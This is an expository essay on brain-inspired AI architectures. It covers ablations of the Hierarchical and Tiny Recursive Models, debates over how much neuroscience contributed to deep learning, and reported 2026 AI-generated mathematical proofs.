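Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Four equal amounts give a ratio of 4, while amounts of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.06. The trained model had a ratio of 90 in the high-level module and 30 in the low-level one, while the two ratios were nearly equal in an untrained model. Higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex differ in a similar way. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is only correlational. The difference between the modules may arise simply because the high-level state has to carry a complete answer that differs from puzzle to puzzle.

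### What the ablations found

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model independently. HRM solved 32% of the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the ARC-AGI-1 score impressive for such a small model. The drop from the public score was fairly large but did not suggest that the model had merely memorised the public tasks.

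Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored about twice as high as an ordinary transformer, but their comparison did not separate the effect of the two modules from that of repeated refinement. ARC Prize replaced only the modules with a transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, and HRM's greater use of computation may explain part of that gap. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two scored equally.

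The outer loop was far more important. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. When run for a single pass, a model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

The model receives a new grid and a code identifying the task, but not the task's examples. It must already have learned from those examples which transformation belongs to the code, so it cannot attempt a task whose examples were not in its training data. When ARC Prize removed all training tasks except the ones used for evaluation, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from fitting the particular tasks in the test, without seeing their answers, and much less came from general skill at such puzzles.

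Wang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the ablation, but they told ARC Prize that giving the model the examples directly had worked well on larger datasets of similar puzzles, and that the codes did better when data was scarce.

### A smaller model without the brain

In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) described the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which drops the biological rationale. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's high-level state is the current answer in encoded form and that its low-level state holds the working. On this view, a network needs to remember its latest answer and how it got there, but it does not need a slow planner and a fast worker. TRM uses one two-layer network for both jobs.

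| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5 to 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards. But the table combines results from two versions of TRM. The version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes, and the version that did best on the mazes solved 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles.

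Wang and colleagues had not published a table of ablations. Jolicoeur-Martineau did, using the Sudoku puzzles:

| Version of TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the answer and the working | 82.4% |
| Working split into several states | 77.6% |
| Answer and working in a single state | 71.9% |
| Errors sent back through only the last steps, as in HRM | 56.5% |

The largest gain came from sending errors back through the whole last cycle of updates. The HRM paper had defended a shortcut that avoided this, partly on biological grounds, but the shortcut greatly reduced performance. HRM's use of two separate networks also reduced performance, but keeping two separate states improved it.

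TRM shared HRM's other limitations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved no puzzles when the correct task code was missing or replaced. Voting among answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle accounted for almost 11 points of its score. The original comparison with language models was also soon out of date. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own results table lists Grok 4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, well above both small models.

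### Fast and slow without two modules

By late 2026, many researchers had examined the two-level design, with mixed results. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reviews their findings. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) found that the low-level module alone did about as well as the complete HRM. Poggio had earlier helped create HMAX, so the group was not hostile to brain-inspired ideas. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) likewise found that transformers with one recurrent state performed comparably. Other results favored the two-level design. TRM lost 15.5 points with a single state, and a two-speed design beat a single-speed one in a study of language models.

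Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM tends to settle into the first stable state it reaches, which may correspond to a wrong answer. They consider this closer to guessing than to working through a plan, and they improved HRM's results considerably with techniques designed around this behaviour.

Glass and colleagues' own model offers a likely explanation for the disagreement. It has one network and one state, but different parts of the state change at different speeds. After each step, every number s in the state becomes

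new s = (1 − a)·s + a·(network's output)

where a is a fixed rate between 1/49 and 1. A number with a rate of 1 keeps only the latest output. After 30 more steps, a number with a rate of 1/7 retains about 1% of what an output originally contributed, while one with a rate of 1/49 retains 54%. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the state, so a passing idea cannot affect the answer unless it persists.

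The new model's best Sudoku score was 92.1%, against 88.3% for a well-tuned TRM with the same number of parameters and the same computation per repetition. It also scored 8.4 points higher than TRM on a mixed set of pencil puzzles and about the same on mazes. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 50.0%, 5.4 points above TRM's published result. Unlike TRM's, its accuracy on Sudoku did not fall sharply late in training.

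The Sudoku ablation tests the mixture of speeds directly, using the networks as they stood at the end of training:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% |
| Answer read from fast and slow parts | 86.9% |
| One speed for the whole state (a = 1/7) | 81.9% |
| No averaging over time | 55.0% |

A state that changes at one moderate speed recovers most of the performance lost without averaging, and using a range of speeds adds another nine points. Of HRM's biologically motivated ideas, this one has held up best under ablation. It works without high-level and low-level modules or a division between planning and detail. This also fits the earlier results, in which a single state succeeded only when part of it changed slowly.

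The support is still narrow, because Glass and colleagues ran this ablation on one kind of puzzle, with two training runs per version, and tried only one speed for the single-speed version. They think the slow part helps mainly by preventing the network from memorising its training puzzles. HRM's account of the brain may have drawn attention to the idea of using several timescales, but it wasn't the only way to reach it, since engineers had used such networks since at least 2007.

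## The dispute over what the record shows, 2015 to 2026

By late 2026 layered networks had plainly succeeded, but the systems modeled most closely on the brain had mostly fallen short of their designers' claims. Researchers disagree about why those systems fell short and how much credit neuroscience deserves for the networks that succeeded.

### Computation and hardware

Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge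 of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton thought researchers kept building systems to work the way they believed their own minds worked, which helped at first but later held them back.

Parts of the record fit Sutton's argument well. A plain network with enough computation set an MNIST record in 2010 without the neocognitron's layout. But in computer vision, Sutton makes an exception for convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are close to what Fukushima took from Hubel and Wiesel. The statistical method that won in speech recognition was the hidden Markov model, which Kurzweil later offered as a model of the cortex.

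Sutton also wanted engineers to build in only general methods of discovery, and a single cortical learning algorithm, if there is one, would be such a method. His argument therefore counts more against Monty than against HTM's learning rules. Monty's designers built in a way of representing objects in space, and Sutton lists both space and objects among the things engineers should not build in.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is in effect a reply, arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the convolutional network, which had nearly all its parts by 1989. Ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications it needed because they spent so much time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, turned out to be good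 at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. For two decades, anyone who judged convolutional networks by their results on large photographs would have underrated them.

Hooker thinks capsule networks may also have been held back by hardware. Their squashing and routing steps run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for matrix multiplication. Sparse networks like Numenta's have faced a similar obstacle, though she expected chip makers to remove it because they agreed that sparsity was commercially valuable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that if companies design their chips around transformers, other kinds of language model may never be tested fairly.

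Hooker's argument explains why some ideas never get a large test, but it doesn't defend an idea that does worse than its rivals in a small one. Capsule networks became more accurate when researchers replaced the routing with fixed connections, and HTM's taxi forecasts improved when Struye and Latré switched off its sequence memory. Slow chips don't explain either result. Hooker's argument is stronger for predictive coding, which nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet but runs slowly on today's chips. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

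### The level of detail

Another explanation is that designers copied the wrong things. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), most of them at DeepMind, use three levels of description associated with the neuroscientist David Marr. For an adding machine, the top level is the goal of finding a sum, the middle is the procedure of adding each column and carrying, and the bottom is the gears or transistors. Hassabis and his co-authors wanted engineers to borrow from the top two levels and treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

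On this view, HTM's designers spent too much effort on dendrites and minicolumns. The neocognitron's history seems to support the view, since later networks kept its layout but dropped its inhibitory cells.

Nobody can easily tell in advance which details matter. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call this the greatest challenge for their field. Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, is more pessimistic. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he argues that researchers need a theory of the computation before they can recognize principles in the data. Many such theories came to neuroscience from other fields, as information theory did from engineering.

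If Gershman is right, people can tell that a system used the "wrong level of detail" only after it has failed, so the diagnosis doesn't explain much. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's design was based on a fairly abstract idea from the brain, but it was still the wrong abstraction, since a mixture of speeds worked better than its two modules in later ablations.

Defenders of detailed models have two replies. The first is that Numenta wanted to explain the cortex as well as build software, and the details were part of what it wanted to explain. The second is that the parts of the cortex may work well only together, so a correct model of one part would look unimpressive alone. That may be true, but anyone who relies on this second reply can no longer test the theory piece by piece.

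### Weak baselines and missing base rates

Some of the gap between claims and results came from how developers tested their own systems. Numenta compared HTM with a poorly configured LSTM on the taxi data, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's developers did not test its two modules separately. Weak baselines explain the inflated claims better than they explain the systems' disappointing performance, because HTM's forecasts are equally accurate whatever model they are compared with.

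The best reply is that a mature baseline also biases a comparison. Backpropagation had been refined for years when Bartunov and colleagues tested its rivals. Outside tests have also confirmed some developers' results, such as HTM outperforming Twitter's anomaly detector.

A different objection applies to the whole record. Most new architectures fail, whatever inspired them, so failures among brain-inspired designs count against brain inspiration only if other designs fail less often. Nobody seems to have measured the failure rate of those other designs.

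The missing success rate for all new architectures greatly affects how much a run of failures shows. Suppose 2% of all new architectures come into wide use. If brain inspiration makes no difference, the chance that ten brain-inspired designs all fail is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If it makes success five times as likely, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Ten failures would therefore favour "no difference" over a fivefold advantage by only about 2.3 to 1.

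Counting successes and failures would also be difficult. Convolutional networks are one of the most successful designs in computing, but it is debatable whether they count as brain-inspired, since backpropagation made them work. If they are excluded, the approach may have produced nothing on that scale. Failed designs that made no claims about the brain tend to be forgotten, whereas HTM had a popular book and a company behind it. Hooker adds that a low success rate should be expected for any kind of new method, because each needs suitable hardware and software as well as a good idea, and can fail if any one of them is missing.

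The base-rate objection has limits. Hawkins and Kurzweil said they had found the main principle of intelligence, and someone who has found it should do much better than average. The objection also doesn't apply to ablations, which compare a system with a modified version of itself.

### What AI borrowed from neuroscience

Hassabis and colleagues argue that neuroscience helps AI in two ways. It suggests new methods, and it can support existing ones, since a method that the brain also uses is probably worth pursuing. Their examples of the first kind go well beyond vision:

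- Temporal-difference learning revises each prediction towards the next one. If a program rates its chance of winning a game at 50% and then, a move later, at 70%, it raises the first estimate without waiting for the result. The method grew up alongside research on conditioning, in which an animal that associates a bell with food can learn to value a light that comes before the bell.
- Experience replay stores past events and trains on them again later. DeepMind's Atari-playing network used it to avoid learning from long runs of nearly identical frames. The biological model is the hippocampus, which appears to replay recent events during sleep and rest.
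- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes a network less likely to memorise its examples. Its inventors had the irregular firing of neurons in mind.
- Elastic weight consolidation slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. Some synapses similarly become harder to change after an animal has learned something.

Zador and colleagues, including Hawkins and LeCun, added the design of the digital computer, for which John von Neumann drew on what little people knew about the brain in the 1940s. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams as a real one does. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the same researchers, made the stronger claim that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". Both papers call for more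 investment in such research, so their accounts of the past also serve as arguments for funding.

Gershman re-examined two standard examples. One is the convolutional network, whose weight sharing requires identical receptive fields across a plane. But in 1959 Hubel and Wiesel described simple cells with fields from 4 to 10 degrees wide, some symmetrical and some not, and in 1974 they reported that fields get larger away from the centre of gaze. Weight sharing therefore contradicted the recordings from the start. Gershman accepts that the visual system inspired these networks, but argues that weight sharing, one of their most valuable features, came from ignoring the biology.

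Gershman's other example is Sutton's own work with Andrew Barto. They published a model of conditioning in 1981 and another in 1990, using largely the same experiments. Only the second used temporal-difference learning, which they had developed in between by working out what problem a learning machine has to solve. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been a powerful inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. This is good evidence that the data were not enough, but it does not show that Sutton would have found the algorithm without them.

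Experience replay, which Gershman doesn't discuss, looks like a stronger example of neuroscience influencing AI, but its history also raises doubts. The theory of hippocampus and cortex may well have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, although engineers already had the technique. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described it in 1992, three years before the main paper that Hassabis and colleagues cite for the theory.

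Attention in transformers is the most disputed case, because these networks underlie today's language models. The 2022 paper calls the brain a loose inspiration for attention-based networks. The 2026 paper connects them to the way the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* disputes this connection. A transformer's attention scores how strongly each pair of words is related, which is not what most neuroscientists mean by attention. And whereas a typical artificial neuron multiplies activities by connection strengths, a transformer's attention multiplies one set of activities by another, an operation the essay calls awkward for real neurons.

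The same essay traces maximum pooling to lateral inhibition and dropout to unreliable synapses, whereas Hassabis and colleagues trace maximum pooling to complex cells and dropout to irregular firing. Once a method exists, it is evidently easy to find a biological counterpart, so a resemblance is weak evidence of where the method came from. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of the workshop behind the 2026 paper of the same name, Anthony Zador himself describes the process as borrowing an idea, "squinting", and translating it into an algorithm.

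The sides also disagree about why convolutional networks took decades to follow from Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries. Zador and his co-authors suggest that few people worked in both neuroscience and AI, while Hooker blames the hardware. The dates mostly favour Hooker. A shortage of such people could explain the 18 years between Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper on cats and the neocognitron, but another 23 years passed between LeCun's zip-code network and AlexNet, when engineers already had the idea.

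The two sides are closer than they sound on the second kind of help, support for existing methods. Gershman recommends looking for convergence. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, the method is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. This is nearly the same as the support Hassabis and colleagues describe. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) proposes that neuroscientists search for such matches, starting from the principles behind generative AI.

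Gershman thinks biology could still give engineers useful direction on energy use. When Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, he told its directors that if they really wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit its computers to the wattage of a light bulb, but they didn't adopt the limit.

### Whether deep learning vindicates the theories

Hierarchy is the idea with the strongest support. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined what activated the units in a network much like AlexNet. Early layers responded to edges and colours, middle layers to corners and textures, and later layers to things like dogs' faces. The network learned these features without anyone specifying them. Fukushima had expected roughly this progression, and similarities between such networks and the monkey visual cortex also support the idea. *Understanding Information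 Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) concludes more generally that artificial and biological systems with the same goal sometimes develop similar mechanisms.

Part of the progression was built into the design, however. A unit in AlexNet's first layer receives a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels, so it could not learn to detect a dog's face of ordinary size. The design lets later layers respond to larger patterns, and training determines which ones.

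The networks also rely less on the arrangement of parts than one would expect from the theories. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually answered "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet usually answered "elephant". Fukushima's network was supposed to recognise an A by the positions of its peak and crossbar. A network with many layers can still identify many photographs from texture, so layers alone do not confirm his account.

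In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard for comparing models with brains. A model's internal activity should match a brain's about as well as one individual's brain matches another's. If one monkey's recordings predicted 80% of the repeatable variation in another's, a model would also have to predict about 80%. Better object recognition alone may not be enough to meet this standard, because the fit between networks and neurons has levelled off.

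Of the other claims, the one about local learning has received little support, since engineers train nearly all leading systems by backpropagation. The claim about prediction has done much better. Language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of text, which is close to Hawkins's idea that a system can learn without labels by predicting its own input. But his later theory concerns what a sensor will detect after it moves, whereas most large models learn from a fixed collection of data. Zador and colleagues consider this one of the models' main weaknesses.

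Transformers also handle text, images and sound with much the same architecture. This makes it more believable that one procedure could do many of the cortex's jobs, as Mountcastle proposed, but it isn't evidence of whether the cortex works that way. Neither Hawkins nor Kurzweil described the procedure that succeeded.

### Recognition and model-building

Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that intelligence requires more than recognition. They contrasted recognition with model-building, which means forming an explanation of how something works and using it to predict, imagine and plan. Gershman was a co-author, so his doubts about neuroscience did not come from a belief that ordinary deep learning was sufficient.

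One of their examples was an unfamiliar handwritten character. A person who sees it once can usually pick out other copies, work out which pen strokes produced it and draw a new one. Another was the video game *Frostbite*. DeepMind's Atari network trained on about 924 hours of play, compared with about two hours for the human player, and still did badly. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while a network trained only to maximise the score has to be retrained.

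Lake and colleagues traced these abilities to concepts that infants already have, such as objects and number, and to the habit of building new ideas from reusable parts. They left open how much of this is innate. Hassabis and colleagues took the criticism seriously but pointed out that networks were making progress on the character task, some by using earlier tasks to learn how to learn new ones. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) makes the related argument that newer, large models reason and use language much as people do but still need actions, reusable parts and a memory for particular events.

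Evidence from mathematics challenges both views. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, which for a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d) are ad − bc and ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts. The question was whether the permanent has a shortcut too.

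The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains Anthropic's answer in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about

2^(k·(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(k·(log n)^(1/3))

steps for a table with n rows, where k is a positive constant. The power of n on the right keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

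This is hard to explain as recognition in the narrow sense of matching an input to a learned pattern. The result covers tables of every size, and a single wrong step would invalidate the proof. Lean, the software that verified each step, would have rejected a text that merely resembled a proof. The same month, an OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that many colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2. A system that only reproduced the prevailing opinion in its training data would have been more likely to answer 2.

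A supporter of Lake and colleagues can answer that the systems must have formed some internal representation of the mathematics, which is what model-building means. That is plausible, though the proofs alone cannot establish it. If so, intelligence does need models, but training can produce them without designers supplying them.

The proofs also do not address much of the 2017 argument. They do not show that a network can learn a new game in two hours, and they involve no physical action. Zador and colleagues accept that AI now solves open mathematical problems, but write that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems it received by October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes.

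Kurzweil's supporters can answer that layered networks found the proofs. But a language model reaches a long proof by repeatedly writing out its working and reading it back. The Transmitter describes this as moving working memory outside the network, into an input that gets longer at every step. This is more like the machinery Kurzweil had to add for structured thought than his hierarchy of recognisers.

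### A label too broad to test

If supporters call every step of the proof an act of recognition, they must say the same of an adding machine, which "recognises" a 7 and an 8, writes 5 and carries 1. Any computer program produces its next state from its current one, so any program is a pattern recogniser in this sense. No achievement or failure of AI could count against a theory that broad.

Sceptics who dismiss language models as mere pattern matchers have the same problem. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from 2021, suggests a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Aaronson (2026) used it as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, after an Anthropic model proved the hypothesis. People can still apply the phrase to such a system, but they can no longer use it to predict what the system will be unable to do.

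Narrower claims are easier to test. Kurzweil's theory, for instance, relies on downward signals, but his team built a successful email system without them. Fukushima's account implies that scrambling the parts of a letter should prevent recognition. Lake and colleagues named tasks and counted hours of practice, so researchers can test later systems against both.

In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he had not imagined AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He still believes that settling P versus NP, the question of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find, requires new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

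That forecast is more useful than the label because it could turn out to be wrong. Testing it requires some agreement about what a new technique is, and experts already describe the VP ≠ VNP proofs differently. Fortnow breaks Anthropic's proof down into a variant of an existing theory, a rank argument and diagonalisation, which he had surveyed in 2000. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had, 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (roughly, "Two AI companies announce proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day").
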